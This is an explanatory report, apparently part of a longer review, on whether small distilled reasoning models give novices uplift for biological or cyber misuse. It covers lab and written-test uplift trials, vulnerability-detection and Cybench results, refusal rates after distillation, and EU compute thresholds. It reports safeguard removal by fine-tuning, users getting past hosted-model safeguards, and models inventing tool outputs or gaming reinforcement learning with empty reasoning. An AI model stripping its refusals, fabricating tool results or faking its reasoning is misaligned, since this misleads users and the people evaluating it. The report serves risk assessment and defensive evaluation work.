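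Romero-Severson and colleagues start from the opposite position, that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology and that there is a large gap between describing a dangerous design and carrying it out. Brent and McKelvey's conversations don't test that gap, because they show what a model can put into words, not what a novice can do with it. The Norwegian case involves hands-on work, but it is a single case that they chose because it succeeded, and it involved chemicals instead of living material. Aum Shinrikyo's failed programme is a case that supports the view that skill is a barrier.

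In the laboratory trial, 55% of novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which supposedly depends on skills that people learn from a mentor, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues take this as a challenge to the assumption that tacit knowledge makes the task hard. They also write that the success rate was much higher than they had expected, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. But more than nine in ten participants failed the core sequence, even with the equipment and materials supplied.

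Many people were held up by choosing the wrong materials, so that failure rate isn't a measure of manual skill. Supporters of Brent and McKelvey could add that participants worked part-time for eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions, while a determined person could keep going for years. Their critics could answer that the trial was easier than a real project, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, simplified the cloning and let people attempt most tasks separately.

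Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. This suggests that video can teach some of the skills that text can't. Tacit knowledge could therefore be a weaker barrier than assessments assume, for reasons other than language models. The videos also raise the baseline for measuring uplift, because anyone with an internet connection can watch them.

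Brent and McKelvey's argument also gives little support to part (b). None of their three models writes a long chain of thought before answering, and the models mostly supplied written know-how. A small model would have to recall or look up that know-how, and small models are weakest at recall.

### What the trials imply for small models

Participants in all three studies used large hosted models. In the laboratory trial these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. A small model from the same period would probably have helped less. If the frontier models raised laboratory success by a modest and uncertain amount, a small model's effect would be even harder to detect.

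On written tests, by contrast, Code World Model, the 32-billion-parameter model in the last section, working alone, beat novices who had only the internet by about 20 points on both the VCT and the HPCT. A novice who copied its answers would have gained as much. On the MBCT, copying would have beaten the scores novices reached with frontier models. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different samples of questions, but a model that runs on a laptop would very likely give novices large uplift on tests of this kind.

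Uplift on written questions would be weak evidence of uplift in the laboratory. In one trial, frontier models helped novices a great deal with written questions about laboratory work. In another, they helped a different group of novices much less with the work itself. The trials also differed in their tasks and participants, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A small model may also be harder to use well, because its user has to catch more mistakes. When participants using frontier models reported 100% confidence in an answer, only about 45% of those answers were right, although 83% of participants had tried to check the models' output. Novices using a small model would face more invented facts and would be no better at noticing them.

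Open models' lack of refusals is one advantage for a malicious user, but it may not have mattered much in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the hosted models' safeguards. The advantage could grow if developers tighten those safeguards.

### The trial that would settle it

A direct test would give the same tasks to four groups. Everyone could browse the web and watch videos, and one group would have nothing else. The other three would also have a frontier model, a small reasoning model without tools, or the same small model with a search tool of its own. Three comparisons would then matter:

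| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Small model against internet alone | Whether the small model gives any uplift |
| Frontier model against small model | How much help disappears with size, including help that depends on facts |
| Small model with search against small model alone | Whether looking up facts restores that help |

If part (b) is right and small models keep the important skill, both groups with the small model should do nearly as well as the group with the frontier model, and clearly better than the control group. If recalled facts matter most, the small model alone should help little beyond what the internet already provides. Adding a search tool should then help only if the model chooses better searches than the user, who can also search. If hands-on skill is the limit, all four groups should do about equally well on the physical steps.

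These comparisons still wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because a frontier model differs from a small one in many ways. A fifth group could use the same small model with its step-by-step thinking turned off, as in the Qwen3 comparisons in the last section. Comparing this group with the one that has thinking turned on would be the closest test of part (b), because it would measure how much the model's reasoning helps the person using it.

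The tasks would need to separate the kinds of help. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a protocol into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who never managed cell culture couldn't try to produce the virus. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest adding obstacles that are hard to diagnose, such as mislabelled samples or missing reagents. Planting such faults in a harmless experiment would measure troubleshooting directly, and the organisers would know the right answer. They could separately score how well people look up a method, plan the order of work, find the fault and carry out the fix.

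Participants would know whether they had a model, but the organisers could hide which one by giving every model the same interface. The organisers would also need to turn off refusals in every model, or the comparison would partly measure safeguards. Images would complicate the comparison, because about 60% of the participants with models in the laboratory trial uploaded them and many small models accept only text.

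The main obstacle is size. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

people. With the rates that Hong and colleagues planned for, this gives about 75 per group. To detect a doubling of the 6.6% that the internet group achieved on the core sequence, it gives about 350 per group, or 1,400 people for four groups. Even for the observed gain in cell culture, the formula gives about 220 per group. Differences between two models would probably be smaller than the difference between a model and no model, and would need more people again.

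Organisers could recruit fewer people by scoring how far each person gets, which gives more information than a single pass or fail. They could also start with computer-based tasks and have each person work under several conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten non-technical participants. This would test planning and diagnosis at a much lower cost, and a smaller laboratory trial could then test whether the gains hold when people use real equipment.

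The trial should also include people with some training, such as biology graduates. Hong and colleagues suggest novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts can check what a model tells them and use the good parts. A small model with sound reasoning but unreliable facts might be of little use to a novice and still save a graduate weeks of failed attempts, a possibility none of the three studies tested.

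## Is the concern stronger for cyber misuse than for biology?

Small reasoning models are a stronger concern for cyber misuse than for biology, at least on short tasks. Developers train them heavily on code, and a computer returns the result of an attempt within seconds, so a model can check its work and find facts it doesn't remember. In tests by Meta, a 32-billion-parameter model nearly matched a much larger one on security puzzles but clearly trailed it on biology. Neither the small model nor the larger open models that Meta tested completed any of the longer exercises.

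### Feedback from a computer and from a laboratory

Suppose a program worked last month and fails today, after 1,024 small changes to its code. A programmer can test the version from halfway through the changes to learn which half contains the fault. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so ten tests find the faulty one. At 30 seconds per test, this takes five minutes, and the programmer needs no prior idea of what went wrong.

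The same search takes far longer in a laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test takes a day and gives the right result 90% of the time. Ten tests take ten days, and the chance that all ten results are right is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises the chance to 75%, but the search now takes 30 days. Real failed experiments are usually even harder to diagnose, because several causes can produce the same blank result.

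Fast command output also reduces how much a model has to remember. A command can show which version of a program is installed, and the manual is often on the same machine. In its cyber tests, Meta gave each model a command line and a Python interpreter, and a separate program ran the model's commands and returned the output directly to it. With this setup, a model can run the right command and read the result to fill a gap in its knowledge that would make a closed-book answer fail.

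A model with these tools can also do the work itself. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reports fast progress by frontier models in both fields. They outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, and in 2025 they began completing cyber tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience. A model that completes a cyber task has already done part of the work, whereas somebody still has to carry out an experiment after a model gives good advice about it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, frontier models helped novices only modestly with that step. However, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that better coding ability also affects biological risk.

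Feedback from a computer has limits too. It helps only if the model reads it, and some of the R1 students invent tool results instead. A remote system may return nothing, or the same "access denied" for many different reasons, so the cause of a failure can be as hard to identify as it is from a blank gel. On a real network, repeated attempts may also alert the people defending it.

### How much security knowledge a small model needs

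A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a program's security. Public catalogues list known vulnerabilities by type. A model with a search tool can read these catalogues, but it first has to recognise what kind of flaw it may be dealing with, much as the model in the medical example had to identify ALS as a possibility before it could look up the gene.

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning distillation helps a small model detect vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The student beat its starting model and both of its teachers. It also beat a version trained to give only the answers, especially on types of vulnerability missing from the training data, so the written reasoning helped the model handle unfamiliar cases.

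However, Nie and colleagues found that training the model on general reasoning data, a public set of worked solutions in mathematics, code and science, did not improve vulnerability detection. They suspect the starting model had already seen similar material. The results in medicine were similar, so the R1 students' contest scores may overstate their skill at security work.

The team also threw away teacher solutions with wrong answers, because the starting model knew too little about security to learn safely from flawed ones. Distillation was supplying facts here as well as a way of reasoning. When the team used extra computing time to have the model answer each problem up to 16 times and took the majority answer, its scores barely rose, unlike the R1 students' scores on AIME.

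Many of the model's false alarms came from missing context. It often suspected a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of processes, because checking for one usually means running the program. When the team gave the model a tool to fetch other parts of a program's code, the resulting agent found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five widely used projects. This task supplies most of the facts, as does a biology question that includes the protocol.

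A second small model allows a clearer comparison of knowledge and reasoning. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) describes a security model from the networking company Cisco. Cisco continued the pretraining of an 8B Llama model on 8 billion tokens of security text, then made an ordinary chat model from it and, later, a reasoning model. It trained the reasoning model by fine-tuning on about two million worked examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed by reinforcement learning. The table covers nine of the ten security tests, leaving out one on severity ratings.

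| Test | What it asks for | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Security model, chat | Security model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-ATE | Techniques in a description of an attack | 13.2 | 35.8 | 49.1 |
| CWE-Prediction | The type of a recent vulnerability | 47.3 | 61.6 | 70.4 |
| CTIBench-RCM | The type of an older vulnerability | 53.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| CTI-Reasoning | Several linked inferences | 33.5 | 36.4 | 41.1 |
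| CTIBench-MCQA | Knowledge of security threats | 60.7 | 65.0 | 69.1 |
| SecEval | General security knowledge | 83.2 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| MMLU, security part | General security knowledge | 76.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| CyberMetric | Security standards and publications | 85.1 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| SecBench | General security knowledge | 74.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 |

The reasoning model scored 5 to 13 points higher than the chat model on the first four tests, while scores on the last four quizzes changed by 2 points or less. We would expect this pattern if reasoning training improves analysis but doesn't affect factual recall. But on the first three tests, the earlier training on security text and chat had already added more than the reasoning training did. On CTIBench-RCM, the earlier training added 17 points and the reasoning training added 5. The chat and reasoning models were also fine-tuned on different data,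 so not all of the difference between them comes from reasoning.

Some of these tests may need little step-by-step reasoning. During early reinforcement learning, the model sometimes gave correct answers after an empty or meaningless chain of thought, and the team had to add a penalty to stop this. On CTI-Reasoning, which Yang and colleagues designed to require several linked steps, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 44.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, which writes no long chain of thought, scored 59.6%. The test has only 200 questions, so its results are noisy, but nothing in them suggests that a small model's reasoning makes up for its size.

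### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can judge correctly whether code is vulnerable without understanding the code. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, asked ten models whether code was vulnerable and why, using 114 pieces of code with a real vulnerability and the repaired version of each. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the known cause, and agreed with human experts about 95% of the time on a sample. The explanation was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but found the true cause in fewer than 10%.

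The team ran a second test on 100 short programs, before and after rewriting them in ways that didn't change what they did, such as renaming variables. A model that follows the logic of the code should do equally well on both versions. The scores below reflect both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, and a vulnerability counts as found only if the model explains it correctly. For the last column, the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for.

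| Model | Thinking | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Original, type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 28.3 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 20.4 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 41.3 | 19.3 | 43.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 51.8 | 12.0 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 |

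QwQ-32B, which runs on a good laptop, did best on both the original and the rewritten programs. Of the ten models, only QwQ-32B and R1 scored above 25 on the rewritten ones. Written reasoning can't fully explain these results, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons at length and lost two-thirds of its score.

Naming the type of vulnerability gives the model a relevant fact, and it helped the large models a lot. It helped Llama-3.1-8B only a little and lowered the scores of the two other small ordinary models. These small models may lack the reasoning to use the fact, which would support part (b) of the hypothesis for code. QwQ-32B had little room to improve.

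Real software is harder than these simple programs. On the 114 real vulnerabilities, even the strongest models scored no more than about 50 on the same measure. Lu and colleagues also found that errors tend to come in groups, because a model that misreads one part of a program bases its next step on the mistake.

### Short puzzles and long exercises

Meta tested Code World Model (CWM) on a knowledge quiz and on practical tasks. The practical tasks included Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional-level competitions in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text. They also included machines from the training site Hack The Box, each of which takes a series of steps to complete. Models had ten 15-minute attempts at each task, and Meta counted the best one.

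| Model | Parameters | Thinking | WMDP cyber quiz | Cybench puzzles solved | Machines completed | Machine steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 32B | Yes | 63.6% | 25.0% | 0 of 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | Yes | 61.4% | 27.5% | 0 of 10 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400B | No | 70.5% | 17.5% | 0 of 10 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480B | No | 69.0% | 25.0% | 0 of 10 | 53.7% |

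CWM scored 91% as high as gpt-oss-120b on Cybench. It scored 71% as high on BioLP-Bench, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols, and 58% as high on the virology test. This is the most direct evidence that a small model loses less ability in cyber than in biology. But it comes from one model, which Meta built for code, and the gap on Cybench is only one puzzle out of 40.

Quiz scores were a poor predictor of puzzle results. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest quiz score and solved the fewest puzzles, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest quiz score and solved the most. On the machines, the two models with better quiz scores completed more of the steps, perhaps because longer exercises depend more on knowing how particular systems work. But four models are too few to be sure, and Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out.

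No model completed a machine, even though Meta told the models which vulnerabilities were present and, whenever one failed a step, gave it the result it needed to continue. In a separate set of 12 exercises, CWM solved one and no model solved more than two. Meta lists too much guessing and too little use of debugging tools among the main causes, so the models got little benefit from instant feedback. The small search agents also tended to guess.

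OpenAI (2025) found an even wider gap between short and long tasks. A version of gpt-oss-120b that it trained specifically on security puzzles came within 3 percentage points of o3 on professional-level ones. But every model it tested scored 0% on all five of OpenAI's simulated networks, even when given a rough plan. The plan should have helped if planning had been the main obstacle, so the models probably failed at carrying out the steps. OpenAI did not report these tests for gpt-oss-20b.

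### Thirty-two steps in a row

AISI's exercise The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a model completes each step with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all of them is

$$P = p^{32}$$

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 73% |
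| 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

A model needs to be about 98% reliable at each step to have an even chance of finishing a long sequence. A difference of a few percentage points per step would barely affect a quiz score, but it greatly changes the model's chance of finishing. Shorter sequences are also hard for weak models. CWM completed 41% of the steps on the Hack The Box machines, and at that rate it would complete five steps in a row about 1% of the time.

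Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones. If all the steps in a milestone succeeded or failed together, a 90% chance of passing each milestone would give a $0.9^9$, or 39%, chance of completing the whole exercise.

Agents can also retry, which matters more. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices every failure and retries once, it completes each step 99% of the time, which raises its chance of finishing the run from 3% to 73%. A second retry raises it to 97%. Even without retrying individual steps, a model with a 3% chance of finishing a run has about a 50% chance of finishing at least one of 20 runs. Retrying on a computer takes little time and few resources, whereas each retry of a laboratory step may take days and use up materials.

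Retries fix only mistakes that the model would not repeat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of the steps are 99.9% reliable after retries, and that each of the other two depends on a fact the model has a 50% chance of having learned. The model then has about a 24% chance of finishing, however often it tries, unless it can find the facts another way. Retries also help only if the model detects that a step failed. If it misreads the output, it may build the next ten steps on the mistake.

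### How far open models trail the frontier

In July 2026, AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It matched each one with an earlier closed model that had a similar score and counted the months between their releases. The open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models AISI tested through most of 2025.

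The lag was shorter on single tasks than on long ones. On 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, a long exercise, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this exercise than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model.

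AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

The 4-to-7-month figure describes models far too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. AISI didn't test phone-sized models, which could be much further behind, especially on long exercises. The figure also doesn't predict when open models will match the newest closed ones. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according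 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Large open models also reduce how much a small one adds to the risk of cyber misuse. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model. Someone who wants help with a cyber task can rent a much stronger open model for a few dollars, so the small model's remaining advantage is that it runs offline.

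## What should developers test before releasing a small reasoning model?

Before release, developers should test a small reasoning model with its refusals removed and with reference documents supplied, because anyone who downloads it can do both. They should run the same tests on the model it started from, on its teacher, and on other models that fit the same device. Most of these tests run automatically and are inexpensive, but few makers of small open models have published similar tests. Rules based on training compute don't make up for this, because distillation uses so little compute.

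### What each kind of test would miss

| Test | What a good score shows | What it would miss in a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz, such as WMDP | The model has stored facts that many texts repeat | Skill at using facts that someone else supplies |
| Closed-book troubleshooting | The model can diagnose a fault from memory | Any gain from reading the manual or the original paper |
| Open-book protocol debugging | The model can find a fault with the right documents in front of it | Whether it would have found those documents, and whether the user could carry out the fix |
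| Multi-step tasks with tools | The model can act, read the result and recover from mistakes | Help to a person who does part of the work |
| Trials with people | People do better with the model than without it | Small effects, and whatever later fine-tuning adds |

Developers should run both closed-book tests, including quizzes, and open-book tests with hand-picked documents, to get a range instead of a single misleading score. Closed-book tests underrate a model that reasons well but recalls poorly, while the open-book tests overrate it because small search agents are bad at finding such documents themselves.

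Scores on multi-step tests also depend on how many attempts the model gets. When Reflection gave its large open model, Beam, ten DNA-design problems, Beam succeeded on 82% of attempts and solved every problem at least once in three tries. On a harder design task, its average score was 27.9%, but its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%. Users can easily retry, so developers should report both the average and the best-of-three score, although the best-of-three score applies only if the user can tell which attempt was best.

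Trials with people can mislead when they are small or lack the right control group. Reflection had 20 people without a science education spend five hours writing a plan for a hazardous virology project, with no lab work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another large open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But every participant had a model, so the trial didn't measure uplift over the usual baseline of internet access alone. It also left out people with biology training.

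### A paired test that isolates distillation

A developer can isolate the effect of distillation by giving the same questions to the starting model, the student and the teacher, each with and without reference documents. Let $S$ be a model's score. Distillation then adds

$$\Delta_{\text{closed}} = S^{\text{closed}}_{\text{student}} - S^{\text{closed}}_{\text{start}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{open}} = S^{\text{open}}_{\text{student}} - S^{\text{open}}_{\text{start}}$$

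and the share of the student's gap to its teacher that documents close is

$$C = 1 - \frac{S^{\text{open}}_{\text{teacher}} - S^{\text{open}}_{\text{student}}}{S^{\text{closed}}_{\text{teacher}} - S^{\text{closed}}_{\text{student}}}$$

Here is an example with invented scores on a protocol-debugging test:

| | Starting model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Open-book | 40 | 60 | 75 |

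Distillation seems to have added only 5 points on the closed-book test, where the student looks far weaker than its teacher. It added 20 points on the open-book test, and access to documents closed 57% of the gap with the teacher. That pattern would support the worry that small models keep procedural reasoning and lose facts. If the student had scored 45 with documents, distillation would have added 5 points on both tests, and the gain from documents would have come from the starting model's ability to read them.

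The design gives a clean answer only under certain conditions:

- The starting model has to be the exact checkpoint that the developer fine-tuned, not a related chat model, as in several studies of the R1 students.
- A fourth model, which the developer fine-tunes on the teacher's final answers without the reasoning, should take the same test, because some apparent gains in reasoning may come from learning the answer format, as with the planning scores that Huan and colleagues measured.
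- As in a trial with people, the developer has to remove refusals from every model first.
- An expert should choose documents that contain the needed facts but not the diagnosis. A further run with a search tool would then show how much is lost when the model has to find the documents itself.

Using the same questions for every model also reduces noise. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two models that answered separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 7 points. When both models answer the same questions, only the questions on which they disagree matter. If the student alone is right on $b$ of $n$ questions and the starting model alone is right on $c$, the standard error of the difference is

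$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 14$ and $c = 4$, the student leads by 10 points with a standard error of about 4.

Researchers have made paired comparisons of this kind for factual recall and refusals, but apparently not for laboratory debugging or cyber tasks. R1, the models distilled from it and their starting models are all openly available, so outsiders could run the missing comparisons now.

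The paired test shows where a student's ability came from, which helps with forecasting. If distillation adds a lot when documents are available, it will probably also improve the next student, made from a better starting model. A release decision also depends on which models people can already run on the same device.

### Testing the large model and releasing both

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b together but tested only the larger one for dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues write that they focused on it because it is more capable. The implied argument is that if the larger model falls short of a danger threshold, the smaller one must too. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" threshold in biology or cyber, even after further training aimed at both fields. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful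 help towards creating a known threat.

The 120b model's results are a reasonable upper limit for the 20b model's. At the longest reasoning setting, the 20b model scores higher on only one of the general benchmarks in the model card, AIME 2025 with tools, and by less than a point.

The weak point is the comparison with other models. OpenAI concluded that the release probably wouldn't advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b. But it compared gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which fits on a laptop. The 20b model does, so it could score below all three and still be the strongest model that many people can run offline. Tests of the 120b model can't show whether the 20b model is the strongest of those.

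The argument also fails once a larger model crosses the threshold. The developer then needs a separate test to measure how far below it the small model falls.

OpenAI's method for testing the larger model is still a good one to copy. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a budget of millions of dollars and tested what that attacker could turn the model into. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with further training scored above the human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded that the model was useless for this purpose.

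### What other developers publish

Meta's report on Code World Model shows that a developer can test a laptop-sized model in both biology and cyber and compare it with larger open models.

Google gives less detail. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models", Google's hosted family. That sentence doesn't name the tests, give scores for biology or cyber, or separate the 31B model from the phone-sized ones, although their risks differ. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous capabilities in "frontier AI models", and a phone-sized model might not count as one. The technical report also commits Google to monitoring how people use the models after release. But the two smallest can run completely offline, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, and Google can't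 monitor offline use.

Microsoft, Alibaba and DeepSeek don't seem to have published comparable biology and cyber scores for the small Phi models, the small Qwen models and the models distilled from R1, respectively. They may have run tests without publishing the results. Shanghai AI Lab has filled part of the gap by testing several small Qwen models on laboratory protocols.

Amazon went much further for a hosted model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an independent uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but it gave meaningful uplift in the radiological domain by improving the technical side of participants' plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. For an open model, developers would need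 such results before release.

### Do refusals survive distillation?

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom, a telecoms company (a different team from the one behind the novice trial), compared all six R1 students with ordinary versions of the models they came from. The questions were in Chinese and covered risks such as discrimination and violations of social values. The refusal test had no questions about biology or cyber.

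| Model | Refusal rate before distillation | Refusal rate after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Average | 60.7% | 59.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

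Distillation barely changed the students' average refusal rate and made harmful answers rarer, but their rate of steering users towards a responsible answer fell from 55.6% to 50.7%. The six students refused 59.4% of the time on average, and all seven R1 models together averaged 60.5%, so R1 itself must have refused about 67% of the time. The students reasoned much more like R1 after distillation but did not pick up its higher refusal rate.

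According to DeepSeek's list, only the 70B student started from a chat model that its developer had already trained to refuse some requests. If so, the other five must have learned to refuse during distillation rather than before it, presumably from the general requests in the bulk text.

When Reflection distilled two large teachers, one of them trained for safety, into Beam, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell slightly, by 4.4% in relative terms, and the model became 9.9% more willing to answer harmless ones. In an earlier experiment, Reflection gave models of 100 and 501 billion parameters the same safety training, and the larger one wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often. A small model may therefore need more careful safety training to be equally useful.

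Developers can also add refusals afterwards. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 examples, which raised the average refusal rate to 66.9% with little change in reasoning scores. (The paper's introduction claims a gain of 18.39% for the full set of R1 models, but its table shows 8.39 points.)

The best evidence for biology comes from SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tested 52 models on 398 high-risk prompts that they should refuse and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. None of the models was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the only small open model was gpt-oss-20b. It refused 37.1% of the high-risk prompts, while gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1%, the highest rate among the open models. The highest rate among hosted models was 96.4%, and the lowest among open models was 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless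 prompts.

Smaller hosted models also often refused less than larger models in the same family. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 46.9% and GPT-5 nano 59.6%. This may reflect the companies' choices more than the models' size, since Anthropic, for instance, reserves its strongest protections for its most capable models.

Refusal rates also differ between evaluators. In Reflection's run of the same benchmark, gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the high-risk prompts, 14 percentage points more than in SecureBio's run. The two teams used different models as judges, and Reflection's panel included gpt-oss-120b itself. Reflection also counted empty answers as refusals, while SecureBio first checked whether the model's reasoning contained the requested information.

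### Why refusals matter less once the weights are public

A refusal rate describes the version that the developer released. Wallace and colleagues found with gpt-oss that further training can bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while leaving scores on tests such as GPQA intact. By contrast, a hosted model's safeguards can improve after release. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and the refusals began coming from the service that delivers the model instead of the model itself.

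An open model that refuses high-risk requests also does little good if another open model answers them. In the BioTIER tests, the most permissive model alone gave a substantive answer to 95% of the high-risk prompts, and adding five more models raised this only to 97.5%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strong safeguards on hosted models likewise offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are free to download.

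However, Marshall and colleagues scored whether a model supplied what the prompt asked for, not whether the answer was correct. A small model that recalls few facts could answer nearly everything and be wrong about much of it, so its answers may not be useful. Refusals in open models still help against casual misuse, since many people will never modify a model.

### How rules based on compute treat a cheap student

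The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then test the model adversarially, reduce any risks found and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals count computing used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning toward this total, but don't mention the computing used to train a teacher model.

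Distillation hardly registers on this scale. A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 operations per parameter per token. If DeepSeek's 800,000 solutions average 5,000 tokens, three passes over them with a 32-billion-parameter student take

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, about one four-thousandth of the threshold. Writing the solutions took 5,000 GPU-hours. At about $10^{15}$ operations per second, that is at most $2 \times 10^{22}$, still only 0.2% of the threshold.

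Counting the starting model's pretraining doesn't change the result for a phone-sized model. By the same rule, a 4-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations, while Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion. Even gpt-oss-120b probably falls below that threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, or at most about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations at the chip's top 16-bit speed. Training the 20b model took a little over a tenth as much compute.

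A company that distils reasoning into someone else's model may not count as its provider under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. Under them, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. This is the more plausible route for a dangerous student model, but someone has to produce the evidence, and user numbers are hard to establish when people copy a model and run it offline. Lowering the compute threshold would not help much, because a threshold low enough to cover a capable student would also cover thousands of harmless models. A threshold based on test scores would work better, provided that developers run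 the tests.

### How much testing is enough?

One argument for lighter testing is that small models recall few obscure facts, make up many others, and do poorly on long tasks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Switzerland, argues for lighter testing based on the attacker's resources. It considers someone trying to build a weapon at home and excludes biological weapons because they need specialised equipment. It calls tests for such weapons important for frontier models but "not a primary concern for a medium-sized open-weight model".

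A burdensome rule could also reduce the benefits of small open models. A clinic can run one without sending patient records to another company, and OpenAI expects open models to matter most in global health, where privacy and cost are constraints. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, gpt-oss-20b scored slightly above o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of 2024. Researchers can also inspect and modify open models in ways that hosted models don't allow.

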